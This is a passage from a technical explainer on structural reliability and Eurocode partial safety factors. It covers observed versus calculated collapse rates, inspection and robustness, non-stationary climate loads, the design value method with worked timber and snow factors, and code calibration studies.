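| Nuclear power plants | 2.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 |

Proske also lists stadiums, with a ratio of 2.5, although the two rates printed for them give 8.5.

The agreement is remarkable because the observed rates include human error and most of the calculations do not. Errors make real structures less safe than calculated, while cautious formulas and quality control make them safer. For most types of structure, the caution and quality control appear to outweigh the errors. Proske calls the difference implicit safety and suggests that engineers could account for it when assessing existing structures.

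These ratios are only rough guides, for several reasons. A calculated failure usually means that one member reaches its limit state at one point, while an observed collapse means that all or part of a building comes down. Many calculated failures would never become collapses, which alone could explain a ratio of three. Proske and Schmid say their 21 publications are not representative of the building stock, and they did not separate buildings by age, code or target. Because the values span eighteen orders of magnitude, a different selection could easily move the median by a factor of ten. Some collapses also go unrecorded, which makes the observed rate too low.

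The results for buildings are much less certain when earthquakes are included. Earthquakes destroyed between 30,000 and 115,000 houses a year from 2015 to 2020. If the world has 1.3 billion buildings, the collapse rate from earthquakes is 7 to 27 times the rate from all other causes except floods. With earthquakes and floods included, Proske and Schmid put the ratio of calculated to observed failures between just under 1 and well over 20.

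Averages also hide differences between countries. Proske and Schmid report high collapse rates in several developing countries, often attributed to human error and a lack of training. They argue that if this explanation is right, a safety concept that excludes human error only partly applies there. Even within Europe, Proske finds that traffic loads have caused road bridges to collapse at a significantly different rate in Italy than elsewhere, probably because of poor maintenance rather than different standards. A country can adopt the Eurocodes' partial factors without the supervision that the targets assume.

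The evidence for improvement over time is stronger. Proske (2019) combined several studies of bridges and found that collapse rates have fallen to their lowest level yet. By the later estimate, the rate for bridges falls by a factor of almost five per century. Codes became more detailed over the same period, but maintenance and training improved too, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the codes.

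### Checking, inspection and robustness

Codes deal with gross errors mainly through organisational measures, such as EN 1990's three levels of checking. Vrouwenvelder remarks that quality assurance and reliability analysis have so far remained separate. No formula converts an independent check into a higher β, so a committee has to judge how much checking is enough.

Checking also depends on who pays for mistakes. The 1988 review found that professionals take a strong interest in controls if they bear the full cost of their own errors. STRUCTURE magazine emphasises safety culture, in which people at every level of an organisation value safety and stay humble and vigilant.

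Probability becomes useful again once a structure exists, because engineers can examine the real object. Suppose the rod holds a test load of 70 kN without damage, as 84% of such rods would. This rules out the weakest rods. With the original normal distributions, the failure probability over the next 50 years falls from 7 in 100,000 to about 3 in a million, and β rises from 3.8 to 4.5. The test would also reveal a rod of the wrong steel or thickness, which a calculation from the drawings could not.

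Vrouwenvelder calls such a proof load the ultimate test, but advises engineers to consider what remains uncertain afterwards, such as future loads. Most inspections provide less information. An inspector may overlook a fatigue crack, and a crack measured at 3 mm may be 2 or 4 mm long. Engineers therefore need to know the probability that a method detects a crack of a given size, which is available for many methods but not all. An inspection can also lower β. In Vrouwenvelder's example of a steel structure inspected after ten years, β first rises because the inspection reduces uncertainty, but later drops below its original course because the measured crack was worse than expected.

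Because inspections cost money, Vrouwenvelder recommends asking beforehand which result would change a decision and how likely it is. If an owner would strengthen a bridge only after finding a crack longer than 10 mm, and such a crack is very unlikely, the inspection may not be worth the money.

Checking and inspection don't help against a hazard nobody has thought of. Vrouwenvelder divides hazards into those engineers foresee and deal with, those known in principle but overlooked or ignored, and those that are unknown. Completely unknown hazards are very rare, and overlooked ones matter more. Codes address both overlooked and unknown hazards with robustness requirements, which limit how far damage can spread, whatever its origin.

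The reasoning splits a collapse into three steps:

P(collapse) = P(event) × P(local damage, given the event) × P(collapse, given the local damage)

The event might be an explosion, a lorry hitting a column or a mistake in the design. Engineers often cannot estimate the probability of the event, but they can reduce the probability that it leads to collapse. Halving the second probability halves the overall probability of collapse from that event, however often the event occurs.

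EN 1991-1-7, the Eurocode for accidental loads, applies this to larger blocks of flats and offices. The designer removes one supporting column at a time from the calculation and checks that the building stays up. The recommended damage limit is 15% of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, on each of two adjacent storeys. If losing a column would cause more damage than that, the designer must treat the column as a key element and make it strong enough for an accidental pressure of 34 kN per square metre, many times a normal floor load. The designer can also tie beams, columns and walls together, so that a floor that loses a support can hang from its neighbours.

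This check uses no target reliability index. The designer needs to know only what would happen if the column failed, not how probable that failure is. Vrouwenvelder suggests that a reasonable estimate of the initial damage could bring robustness back into the cost optimisation, but this would reintroduce the failure probability that the rule was meant to avoid.

### Loads that change

These methods all use past loads to predict future ones. Engineers fit a distribution to decades of wind, snow or flood records and extrapolate. The records are often too short even if the climate is stable. After the Elbe flooded in 2002, 2006, 2011 and 2013, there was a proposal to raise the flow that structures along the river must withstand from 4,000 to 4,545 cubic metres per second. A structure that met its target at the old figure would then miss it, even though neither the structure nor the target had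 changed.

In a changing climate, the distribution of a load changes over time, and engineers call such a load non-stationary. If the mean and standard deviation of the load on the hanging rod both rise by 10%, β falls from 3.8 to 3.2 and the failure probability becomes about nine times as high. The characteristic value also no longer matches its definition. If the yearly maximum wind load follows a Gumbel distribution with a coefficient of variation of 0.20, then after a 10% rise in all loads, the level previously exceeded once in 50 years on average would be exceeded about once in 21 years.

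In June 2025 more than 50 specialists from 14 countries, including climate scientists, engineers, owners and public authorities, met in Copenhagen and agreed on a statement, JCSS's *Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025). They concluded that structures built now will most likely fail to meet society's expectations for safety towards the end of their lives, 50 to 150 years from now, and that this is unacceptable. Climate models cannot simply replace the old records, because future loads depend on how far the world cuts its emissions, which nobody can predict, and because the climate may pass tipping points that change the weather abruptly.

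The statement calls for a method that combines several climate models and allows revision as data arrive, so that structures can keep to past performance standards as far as feasible. It does not propose a new target. JCSS set up a four-year task force to develop the method. The task force is scheduled to produce basic documents by the second year, an ISO standard or an addendum to ISO 2394 by the third, and Eurocode amendments or advice for national authorities by the end of the fourth.

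American standards have the same problem. The wind speed maps in the 2022 edition of ASCE 7 and all earlier editions use only historical data, according to *Do the ASCE 7 wind speed maps include the effects of climate change*, from the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA). A committee is preparing a chapter on future conditions for the 2028 edition, which designers and authorities can choose to use. An ASCE technical report had already outlined methods for updating design standards, according to BD+C's *Report covers how to bolster civil structures and infrastructure systems* (2025).

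NIST takes a similar view in *Forward-Looking Building Standards Workshops and Roadmap*, a project page from April 2026. It says the current approach to structural reliability needs revision because methods based on historical events do not adequately address changing hazards. Engineers currently handle the problem case by case, so their answers vary widely between projects. NIST and ASCE planned four workshops on the subject for 2025, and Obeysekera, Goupil and colleagues (2026) compiled the results in *Forward-Looking Codes and Standards* in August 2026. Their volume on design criteria lists non-stationary reliability, service life and the loss of structural capacity among the subjects that still need research. Their volume on hazards adds the conversion of climate projections into design criteria, which is the step a code committee needs most.

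Until that research is complete, a committee that sets a wind load for 2075 has to rely on judgement more than its predecessors did. The Bayesian interpretation permits this, because a degree of belief does not require a stable record. But the usual check on such beliefs is comparison with long experience, and nobody has yet experienced the climate of 2075.

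## How does a target become a partial factor?

A committee that has agreed on a target reliability index β and on the distributions of loads and strengths can calculate partial factors with the design value method, which CEN describes in an annex to EN 1990. β sets the required margin, and the method splits it between the load and the strength to give each a design value. Each partial factor is the ratio between the design value and the characteristic value.

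### Dividing the margin

The hanging rod's β was the distance between its mean strength and its mean load, divided by σ, the standard deviation of the margin. A rod that exactly meets its target therefore has a distance of βσ between the two means. Since σ² = σ_R² + σ_E², σ is also equal to σ_R²/σ + σ_E²/σ, and the distance splits into a strength part and a load part:

μ_R − μ_E = β (σ_R/σ) σ_R + β (σ_E/σ) σ_E

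The ratios in brackets are the sensitivity factors. CEN writes α_R = σ_R/σ for strength and α_E = −σ_E/σ for load effect, with a minus sign because a higher load is unfavourable. Moving the strength terms to the left and the load terms to the right gives:

μ_R − α_R β σ_R = μ_E − α_E β σ_E

The left side is the design value of the strength and the right side is the design value of the load effect. For the rod, the standard deviation is 6 kN for the strength and 8 kN for the load, and σ is 10 kN, so α_R is 0.6 and α_E is −0.8. The design strength is 76 − 0.6 × 3.8 × 6 = 62.3 kN, and the design load is 38 + 0.8 × 3.8 × 8 = 62.3 kN.

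This shared value is the most probable failure point. The rod is more likely to fail because moderately weak steel carries a moderately high load than because very weak steel carries an average load or average steel carries an enormous one. In *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration*, Sørensen (2002) describes partial factors as ratios between the values at this point and the characteristic values.

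The square of each sensitivity factor is one quantity's share of the total variance, so the squares add up to 1. The load contributes 64% of the rod's variance and the strength 36%, so the design load is 3.04 standard deviations from its mean and the design strength only 2.28.

### Why the sensitivity factors are fixed

Each sensitivity factor depends on both standard deviations, so a timber committee could not set its factor without knowing how much the snow load varies. A member's standard deviation also depends on its size, which the designer is trying to find. Köhler shows this with a tension rod whose sensitivity factors depend on its cross-section. An engineer has to solve the whole reliability problem to find these factors, and then no longer needs design values.

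CEN avoids both problems by using 0.8 for strength and −0.7 for load effect in all ordinary cases. At a β of 3.8, the strength then has a 1 in 845 chance of being below its design value, and the load effect has a 1 in 256 chance of exceeding its design value. The probability for strength doesn't depend on the load effect, or vice versa, so load and material committees can work separately.

The squares of 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 1.13 instead of 1. A pair of sensitivity factors whose squares add up to exactly 1 fits only one ratio between the two standard deviations. A slightly larger pair is too cautious for some structures but reaches the target for a range of them, an argument that Köhler traces to work by König and Hosser in 1981. With the fixed values, the hanging rod would need a mean strength of 77.5 kN instead of 76 kN, and its β would be 3.95.

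CEN allows the fixed values if the standard deviation of the load effect is between 0.16 and 7.6 times that of the strength. For normal distributions and a target of 3.8, they lead to these results:

| Standard deviation of load effect, divided by that of strength | β reached |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 3.4 |
| 0.39 | 3.8 |
| 0.88 | 4.0 |
| 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 7.6 | 3.0 |

The permitted range is therefore wider than the range in which designs reach the target, 0.39 to 1.8. Köhler puts the limits slightly further apart, at about 0.3 and 2.1, where β is still 3.7. The shortfall is usually small. For example, a light steel roof that carries almost only snow might have a ratio of 2 and a β of about 3.75.

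Outside the permitted range, CEN uses ±1.0 for the quantity with the larger standard deviation and ±0.4 for the other. β therefore jumps from 3.0 just below a ratio of 7.6 to 4.0 just above it, so two nearly identical structures can have failure probabilities of about 1 in 800 and 1 in 28,000.

A load that accompanies a more important one gets a sensitivity factor of −0.28 (0.4 times −0.7), so its design value is much closer to its mean.

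### The formulas

The equations so far assume normal distributions. For other distributions, the method keeps the same probabilities and finds the design value that corresponds to them. With μ for the mean and V for the coefficient of variation, the design values are:

- **Normal:** X_d = μ (1 − αβV)
- **Lognormal:** X_d = μ exp(−αβs) / √(1 + V²), where s = √ln(1 + V²)
- **Gumbel:** X_d = μ {1 − (√6/π) V [0.577 + ln(−ln Φ(−αβ))]}

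For lognormal quantities with V below 0.2, CEN permits the simpler formula μ exp(−αβV) for the design value. The same formulas give the characteristic value if the chosen fractile replaces the design probability. For the 5% fractile of a strength, for example, −1.645 replaces −αβ.

The factor for a strength is the characteristic value divided by the design value, and the factor for a load is the design value divided by the characteristic value. For a lognormal strength the mean cancels out, which leaves:

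γ_M = exp[(0.8β − 1.645) s]

### Four worked factors

The inputs for the four examples come from Köhler and colleagues, who adapted them from the JRC background report. All means are scaled to 1 unless stated otherwise, and the target reliability index is 3.8 over 50 years.

The bending strength of solid timber is lognormal with V = 0.20, so s = 0.198. The characteristic value (the 5% fractile) is 0.708 and the design value is 0.537, so the partial factor is 0.708/0.537 = 1.32.

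**Glued-laminated timber (glulam)** is made of boards glued together, so a knot in one board weakens the member less, and V is only 0.15. The characteristic value is 0.774 and the design value is 0.628, so the partial factor is 1.23.

Permanent load is normally distributed with a coefficient of variation of 0.10, and its characteristic value is the mean. The design value is 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.10 = 1.27 times the mean, so the partial factor is 1.27.

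These three factors leave out model uncertainty. Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019), in *Calibrating Partial Factors*, show that a complete factor is the product of one part for the material or load and another for model uncertainty. Köhler and colleagues give the bending formulas for timber a model uncertainty with a mean of 1 and a V of 0.10, and use the same values for calculating load effects. The squares of the material V and the model V add, so the combined V for timber is about 0.22. This lowers the design value to 0.497 and raises the factor to 1.42.

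**Snow** calculations must include model uncertainty from the start, because it is larger than the variation in the weather. The largest snow load in 50 years follows a Gumbel distribution with a mean of 1 and a V of 0.20. The model uncertainty has a mean of 0.81 and a V of 0.26, meaning that real loads average 81% of the model's predictions. If the product of the two variables also follows a Gumbel distribution, its V is 0.33 and the design value is 3.87 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.85. The characteristic value, which the load has a 2% chance of exceeding in any year, is 0.821. The factor is therefore 2.26. Including uncertainty in the load effect, with a V of 0.10, would raise it to 2.32.

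| Quantity | Factor without model uncertainty | Factor with model uncertainty | Factor in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid timber | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| Glulam | 1.23 | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| Permanent load | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| Snow | – | 2.26 | 1.5 |

The first three code factors are close to the calculated ones, but this doesn't show that anyone derived them this way, since most Eurocode factors come from building tradition. The two timber factors match only if the calculation leaves out model uncertainty, whereas the permanent load factor matches better when the calculation includes it.

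Comparing factors one at a time is also a rough test, because different sets can produce the same structure. For a six-metre beam with a target of 4.2, Köhler finds factors of 1.18 on strength, 1.10 on self-weight and 1.31 on the variable load. Factors of 1.05, 1.34 and 1.44 give the same beam. A low load factor is therefore harmless if the strength factor is high enough to compensate. In the table, however, every code factor is below the calculated factor that includes model uncertainty, so none can compensate for another.

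The choice of distribution explains part of the gap for snow, which is too large to be due to rounding. When CEN evaluated the target indices in EN 1990, it simplified by using normal distributions for variable loads, but it acknowledges that extreme value distributions (the family that includes Gumbel) would be more appropriate. With a normal distribution, the snow factor would be 1.86. Snow maps in several European countries are also conservative, which adds some hidden safety.

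The rest of the gap comes from using the same factor of 1.5 for snow, wind and the load on floors. Nadolski and colleagues conclude that these loads need different factors because their uncertainties differ. Some older codes did treat them differently. A former Hungarian standard, for example, set its snow factor between 1.40 and 1.75, depending on snow's share of the total load. Köhler and colleagues arrive at 2.35 for snow when they optimise all the load factors together. Targets and load factors for the second-generation Eurocodes were still being debated when *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) proposed a method for setting them.

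Structural steel shows how much a factor depends on the definition of the characteristic value. Steel has a safety margin even though its code factor is 1.0 because, as Taras points out, its real yield strength is usually well above the guaranteed minimum that designers use as the characteristic value. In the inputs from Köhler and colleagues, this minimum is 83% of the mean, and only about 1 in 10,000 pieces of steel would fall below it. The design value for a β of 3.8 is less cautious, at 86% of the mean, so the calculated factor, without model uncertainty, is 0.97.

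### The same factors at other targets

The next table repeats the calculation for EN 1990's three consequence classes, leaving out model uncertainty for timber and permanent load:

| Class | β | Failure probability | Solid timber | Permanent load | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| CC2 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 2.26 |
| CC3 | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 2.54 |

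Moving from CC2 to CC3 raises the timber factor by 8% and makes failure 8.5 times less probable. Moving from CC2 to CC1 lowers the factor by 8% and makes failure 6.7 times more probable. The load factors change too, so a CC3 timber beam has to be 11% stronger than a CC2 beam if it carries only permanent load, and 22% stronger if it carries only snow.

This is why EN 1990 can account for a higher consequence class by increasing loads by 10% (K_FI = 1.1). That increase provides almost all the extra strength that the beam under permanent load needs, but less than half of what the beam under snow needs.

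It also gives a committee that can't decide between two classes another reason to choose the higher one.

However, an ordinary error in the inputs can cancel the difference between two classes. If the V of timber strength is 0.25 rather than 0.20, the CC2 factor should be 1.41, almost the same as the CC3 factor in the table. Leaving out model uncertainty has a similar effect. When it is included, the code's timber factor of 1.30 corresponds to a β of about 3.3 on the strength side, which is the target for CC1, the class that includes greenhouses. Setting class targets half a unit of β apart therefore makes sense only if the committee uses the same inputs for every class.

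### How better evidence earns a smaller factor

Because a factor depends on scatter, a builder who reduces the scatter can justify a smaller one. Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, derive a simple rule for this. At a β of 3.8, the term 0.8β − 1.645 in the lognormal formula is about 1.4. If quality control reduces the coefficient of variation by ΔV, the old factor can be divided by:

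r = exp(1.4 ΔV)

A reduction from 0.20 to 0.15 gives an r of 1.07, which accounts for the difference between the calculated factors for solid timber and glulam.

Quality control reduces scatter because inspectors test samples from each batch and reject the batch if the results are poor. Weak or erratic batches are more likely to fail the test, so the accepted material is more uniform than what the factory produced. Bakeer and Jäger calculate the effect with Bayes' theorem, weighting each possible mean and standard deviation by the probability that a batch with those values would pass.

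They apply this to a concrete-block wall 3.3 metres high and 24 centimetres thick, with a partial factor of 1.5. Three quantities are controlled: the strength of the blocks, the strength of the mortar, and the eccentricity, which is the load's distance from the centre line of the wall. Eccentricity depends on workmanship, and the wall passes the workmanship check if none of ten random measurements shows an eccentricity above 12 millimetres, which is 5% of the wall's thickness.

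| Quantity | Change in wall strength for a 1% change | V before control | V after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block strength | 0.585% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Mortar strength | 0.162% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Eccentricity | 0.275% | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The coefficient of variation (V) of the wall's strength, including a small model uncertainty, falls from about 0.20 to 0.15, and the partial factor falls from 1.5 to 1.40. With cautious upper estimates of the scatter before and after control, the factor falls to 1.38 instead. Bakeer and Jäger estimate the material saving at about 8%.

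Controlling only the blocks lowers the factor to 1.45, and controlling only the workmanship lowers it to 1.46. Controlling only the mortar barely lowers it, even though the mortar's V falls as much as the blocks' does. The wall's strength is not very sensitive to mortar, and contributions are squared before they are added, so mortar accounts for only about 5% of the variance and money for testing it would be better spent on the blocks or the workmanship.

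The percentage reductions are more convincing than the factors. For the wall before any control, the formula gives a factor of about 1.32 rather than 1.5. Bakeer and Jäger use the formula only to calculate the improvement, so they keep the extra margin in the traditional 1.5 without explaining it. European law also requires manufacturers to test many construction products. If the factor of 1.5 already assumes this testing, part of the discount would credit a builder twice for the same controls. The results come from a simulation of one wall, so a committee would need production data from real factories before adopting them.

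The second-generation Eurocode for concrete, EN 1992-1-1:2023, already has a procedure of this kind. Its default factors, as Feiri, Lux and colleagues, in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* (2026), list them, are 1.5 for concrete, 1.15 for reinforcing steel and 1.4 for shear in members without shear reinforcement. An annex lets engineers reduce these factors if they have better knowledge of the materials, dimensions or model uncertainty and the producers work under strict quality control. The formula is:

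γ_M = exp(0.8βV) / μ

Here V combines the scatter of the material, the dimensions and the design formula, and μ is the ratio of the mean strength to the characteristic strength.

Feiri and colleagues warn that this shortcut can be unsafe. They took a strength that is the product of three uncertain quantities, applied a factor of 1.60 and calculated β in several ways. The annex formula gave 4.29, while a full simulation gave 3.57, which corresponds to a failure probability 20 times as high. With other inputs, the two values were 4.98 and 4.56.

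The shortcut may be less dangerous than it appears from these numbers. The function Feiri and colleagues tested has three uncertain quantities on the strength side and no uncertain load. When strength is the only source of uncertainty, its sensitivity factor should be 1.0 rather than 0.8, and that change alone would lower the first result from 4.29 to about 3.4. They also used normal distributions, while the formula suits lognormal ones. Even so, the example is a good reason not to use 0.8 where one side contributes most of the uncertainty, and they recommend the annex mainly for preliminary estimates.

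On a building site, using a smaller factor also depends on the contractor. The London-based Institution of Structural Engineers advises designers to agree on maximum deviations and a quality control regime with the contractor, then monitor the results. It adds that a smaller factor saves little or nothing where a member's size is determined by something other than strength, such as deflection or minimum reinforcement.

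## How is a whole code calibrated, and do its designs meet the target?

The design value method gives one factor for one load or strength. A code applies the same short list of factors to thousands of different designs, from concrete floors that mostly carry their own weight to light steel roofs that mostly carry snow. The uncertainty in loads and strengths differs from design to design, so no short list can bring every design exactly to the target, and calibrating the code means finding the list that brings them closest.

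A single ratio of mean strength to mean load gives different reliabilities to members whose loads vary by different amounts. For example, consider two rods whose strengths both have a coefficient of variation of 0.10. The coefficient of variation of the load is 0.10 for the first rod and 0.20 for the second. By the logarithmic formula that Galambos used for steel beams, the first rod needs a ratio of 1.71 to reach a β of 3.8, and the second needs 2.34. If the code allows only one ratio for both, 1.87 minimizes the sum of the squared deviations from the target β. The first rod then has a β of 4.4, or a failure probability of 1 in 210,000, and the second has a β of 2.8, or 1 in 390.

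Suppose four out of five rods carry steady loads and the committee weights each type by how common it is. The best ratio drops to 1.76, which lowers the erratic rod's β to 2.5, a failure probability of 1 in 175. The rarer a type of design is, the less this calculation protects it. A second ratio would solve the problem, but engineers would have another number to look up.

### The procedure

Faber and Sørensen (2003), in *Reliability based code calibration*, described a procedure that the JCSS recommends. According to Köhler and colleagues, it has seven steps and became the basis for the calibration rules in the 2015 edition of ISO 2394. Sørensen had explained the steps a year earlier:

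1. Define the scope, meaning the class of structures and the types of failure that the factors will cover.
2. Set the target, either from a published table or from accepted practice.
3. Choose the format: how many factors there will be, and whether the load factors will be the same for every material.
4. List the typical failure modes, write a design equation and a limit state for each, describe the loads and strengths by distributions, and estimate how often each check occurs in practice.
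5. Choose a measure of closeness to the target.
6. Find the factors that minimise this measure.
7. Verify the result.

For the third step, Sørensen advises keeping the factors as few and as general as possible for practical use, but notes that many factors are needed to make many types of structure both safe and economical.

The usual measure of closeness is a weighted sum of squared deviations:

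W(γ) = Σ wⱼ (βⱼ(γ) − β_t)²

Here γ is the set of partial factors, βⱼ is the reliability index that design j reaches with those factors, β_t is the target, and wⱼ is the weight of design j, with all weights adding up to 1. For each trial set of factors, a computer sizes every member so that it only just passes the check, calculates its β and adds up the deviations. It then changes the factors and repeats the calculation until the sum stops falling.

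This measure treats a β of 2.8 and a β of 4.8 as equally bad if the target is 3.8, even though the first design is far more likely to hurt someone. A committee could compare failure probabilities instead of reliability indices. The design with a β of 2.8 would then count about 1,200 times as much as the one with 4.8, and the weakest designs would determine nearly everything. Hansen and Sørensen proposed a measure between these extremes. If d is the amount by which β exceeds the target, the penalty is:

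4.35d + exp(−4.35d) − 1

The penalty for falling half a unit short of the target β is 4.4 times the penalty for exceeding it by half a unit, and for a full unit the ratio is 21. Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, consider an asymmetric penalty more justified than a symmetric one, because a failure often costs far more than an overdesigned member. In their calculation for the shear strength of concrete, however, the asymmetry raised the best factor by only 4%. A committee can also set a minimum β for each failure mode, which would have protected the erratic rod.

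Sørensen gives a more general version of the problem that has no target and optimises the partial safety factors directly for cost. Slobbe and colleagues decided against this because it would require estimates of failure consequences and interest rates for the next 50 to 100 years. They accepted the targets in EN 1990 instead.

The calculation is now quick enough to be practical. Slobbe and colleagues tested 15,120 combinations of dimensions, materials and loads in about an hour. A reduced set of 252 took less than a minute and gave practically the same factor, because error in the shear formula affected it much more than slab thickness or concrete grade did.

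The weights are a bigger problem, because nobody keeps a register of design situations. Köhler and colleagues give reinforced concrete in bending a weight of 40%, masonry 12%, and solid and glued-laminated timber about 5% together. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023), in *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes*, used European production statistics and got 48%, 5% and 10% respectively. For the loads, they assumed from engineering judgement that imposed load (people, furniture and goods) governs 60% of designs, wind 30% and snow 10%. Nadolski and colleagues could not say which mixtures of wind and permanent load are typical, because wind mostly pushes sideways while permanent load acts downwards. They therefore used two alternative sets of weights.

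### Three rules for combining loads

Köhler and colleagues applied this method to the second-generation Eurocodes. The new EN 1990 offers three rules for combining a permanent load G with a variable load Q, and each country has to choose one:

- **Rule 8.12** uses the full factors, 1.35 G + 1.5 Q.
- **Rule 8.13** takes the larger of two sums. The first reduces the variable load, 1.35 G + ψ × 1.5 Q, where ψ is 0.7 for imposed load, 0.6 for wind and 0.5 for snow. The second reduces the permanent load, 0.85 × 1.35 G + 1.5 Q.
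- **Rule 8.14** takes the larger of 1.35 G with no variable load and the same second sum.

For a floor beam with a permanent load of 80 kN and an imposed load of 20 kN, the required design strength is 138 kN under Rule 8.12, 129 kN under Rule 8.13 and 122 kN under Rule 8.14.

The test set contained 810 design equations. They covered nine failure modes: bending of steel, reinforced concrete, glued-laminated timber, solid timber and aluminium; compression of concrete; masonry; and pile and shallow foundations. Köhler and colleagues combined each mode with wind, snow and imposed load in varying proportions. The variable load contributed between 30 and 80% of the total for steel beams, for example, but only 10 to 50% for foundations. The factors on the strength side stayed at their existing values. The results for a 50-year period, against a target of 3.8 (1 in 14,000), were:

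| Rule | Weighted average β | Failure probability at that β | Standard deviation of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.12 | 3.74 | 1 in 11,000 | 0.46 |
| 8.13 | 3.51 | 1 in 4,500 | 0.39 |
| 8.14 | 3.48 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.37 |

Designs under Rule 8.12 come closest to the target β on average, but their β varies the most. The other two rules give a more consistent but lower β. *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* (Croce, Formichi and Landi, 2022) also found a lower average β under Rule 8.13 than under Rule 8.12.

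Under Rule 8.12, β ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000. The least reliable design in the set is therefore about 2,400 times as likely to fail as the most reliable, although both have exactly the minimum strength the code requires.

An average β also makes a code look safer than it is. Failure probability rises steeply as β falls, so the weak designs add much more risk than the strong ones remove. If the reliability indices followed a bell curve with a mean of 3.74 and a standard deviation of 0.46, the average failure probability would be about 1 in 2,900, nearly five times the probability implied by the target β of 3.8. About one design in six would fall below 3.3, EN 1990's target for greenhouses. The code nearly meets 3.8 as an average, but roughly half the designs miss it if it is a minimum.

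Köhler and colleagues then allowed a separate factor for each type of variable load and, using Rule 8.12, chose the values that minimized the sum of squared deviations. These were 1.19 for permanent load, 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for imposed load. The standard deviation of β dropped from 0.46 to 0.24. Most of the remaining scatter was between materials, and the load factors could not remove it. Assuming the same average and bell curve as before, the smaller standard deviation would reduce the average failure probability to about 1 in 7,200.

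The effect on individual designs varies a lot:

| Characteristic loads | Required strength, existing factors | Required strength, calibrated factors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kN permanent, 20 kN imposed | 138 kN | 127 kN | −8% |
| 50 kN permanent, 50 kN imposed | 143 kN | 140 kN | −2% |
| 50 kN permanent, 50 kN wind | 143 kN | 157 kN | +10% |
| 20 kN permanent, 80 kN snow | 147 kN | 212 kN | +44% |

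Heavy floors would become slightly lighter, and light roofs in snowy places would need far more material.

### Margins hidden in the load maps

These calculations may underestimate the safety of real roofs because they assume that the snow and wind loads in national maps are correct. Formichi and colleagues compared the maps with measurements from national weather services. In Germany, the characteristic snow load calculated from the measurements averaged 71% of the value on the map, and the characteristic wind pressure averaged 83%. A designer who follows the map therefore builds in extra strength before applying any partial factor.

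The margin is not the same everywhere. Under the distributions that Formichi and colleagues assume, the map still understates the wind pressure at about one German site in five, and the snow load at about one in sixty. They therefore ran the calibration three times: without the map margin, with a margin that varies between sites, and with the average margin at every site. The middle version is the most realistic for a national code. Under Rule 8.12 and the existing factors, the average β was 3.82 without the margin, 3.90 with the varying one and 3.98 with the uniform one. The best factors were:

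| Load | No map margin | Margin varies by site | Same margin everywhere | Existing factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| Snow | 2.52 | 1.96 | 1.80 | 1.5 |
| Wind | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.76 | 1.5 |
| Imposed | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.5 |

The map margin accounts for more than half of the apparent shortfall in the snow factor but only about a fifth of the shortfall in the wind factor. Both factors remain well above 1.5 even with the margin included.

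The low factor for permanent load, 1.10, is less convincing. It was the lowest value that Formichi and colleagues searched, so the mathematical optimum may be lower still. They doubt that designers would accept it, and the American team had the same doubt in 1980 when its own optimum was also 1.10. This factor barely covers errors in calculating the load's effects, so it leaves no margin for a slab poured slightly too thick.

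They also found that the optimum is flat, so quite different pairs of factors fit almost equally well, and a small change in the inputs can move the best pair a long way. If a committee keeps 1.35 for permanent load and wants one factor for all variable loads, the best value is 1.57 without the map margin and 1.52 with the varying one. The existing pair of 1.35 and 1.5 is therefore close to the best possible with only two load factors, at least for German conditions. Formichi and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Eurocodes meet their recommended targets when the calculation includes the map margins, and that leaving the margins out would lead committees to raise the factors and require more material without justification.

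Even without the map margin, the average β of 3.82 is higher than the 3.74 that Köhler and colleagues obtained for the same rule. Part of the difference comes from the assumed strength of reinforcing bars. Köhler and colleagues put a bar's guaranteed strength at 93% of its mean strength. Formichi and colleagues cite Italian bars with a guaranteed strength of 450 newtons per square millimetre and a measured mean of 528, a ratio of 85%. The lower ratio raises the bars' mean strength in the calculation by about 9%, and bars govern nearly half of the designs by weight.

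*Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) covers another large set of design situations. The average β generally exceeded the target, but the scatter was large and a "non-negligible" percentage of situations fell short. Across the three calculations, the average is slightly above or slightly below 3.8, depending on inputs that experts can reasonably dispute. The level of safety is uneven in all three, and Köhler and colleagues consider the scatter a more robust result than the average.

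### What countries do with their own parameters

The calculations so far have used the factors that CEN recommends, but a design must follow the nationally determined parameters of the country where the building stands. *State of harmonised use of the Eurocodes* (Sousa, Dimova and colleagues, 2019) counts 1,506 of these parameters in the 58 parts of the first-generation Eurocodes. They include partial factors, snow maps and choices between permitted methods.

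The European Commission asks countries to depart from the recommended values only where geography, geology, climate or a specific level of protection makes it necessary. Sousa and colleagues examined the choices of 30 countries and found that they had accepted 73% of the recommended values. Acceptance was highest for steel structures, at 83%, but only 54% for EN 1990, which contains the load factors. Lithuania and Slovenia accepted more than 90% of all recommended values, while Denmark, France and the United Kingdom accepted about half, most probably because they wanted to keep their own design traditions.

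In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, Markova, Sousa and colleagues calculated how these choices affect β. They designed five types of member (beam, column, slab, tie and wall) in concrete, steel, steel-concrete composite, timber and masonry, using the parameters of 20 countries. The floors included those of homes, offices, theatres, sports halls and department stores.

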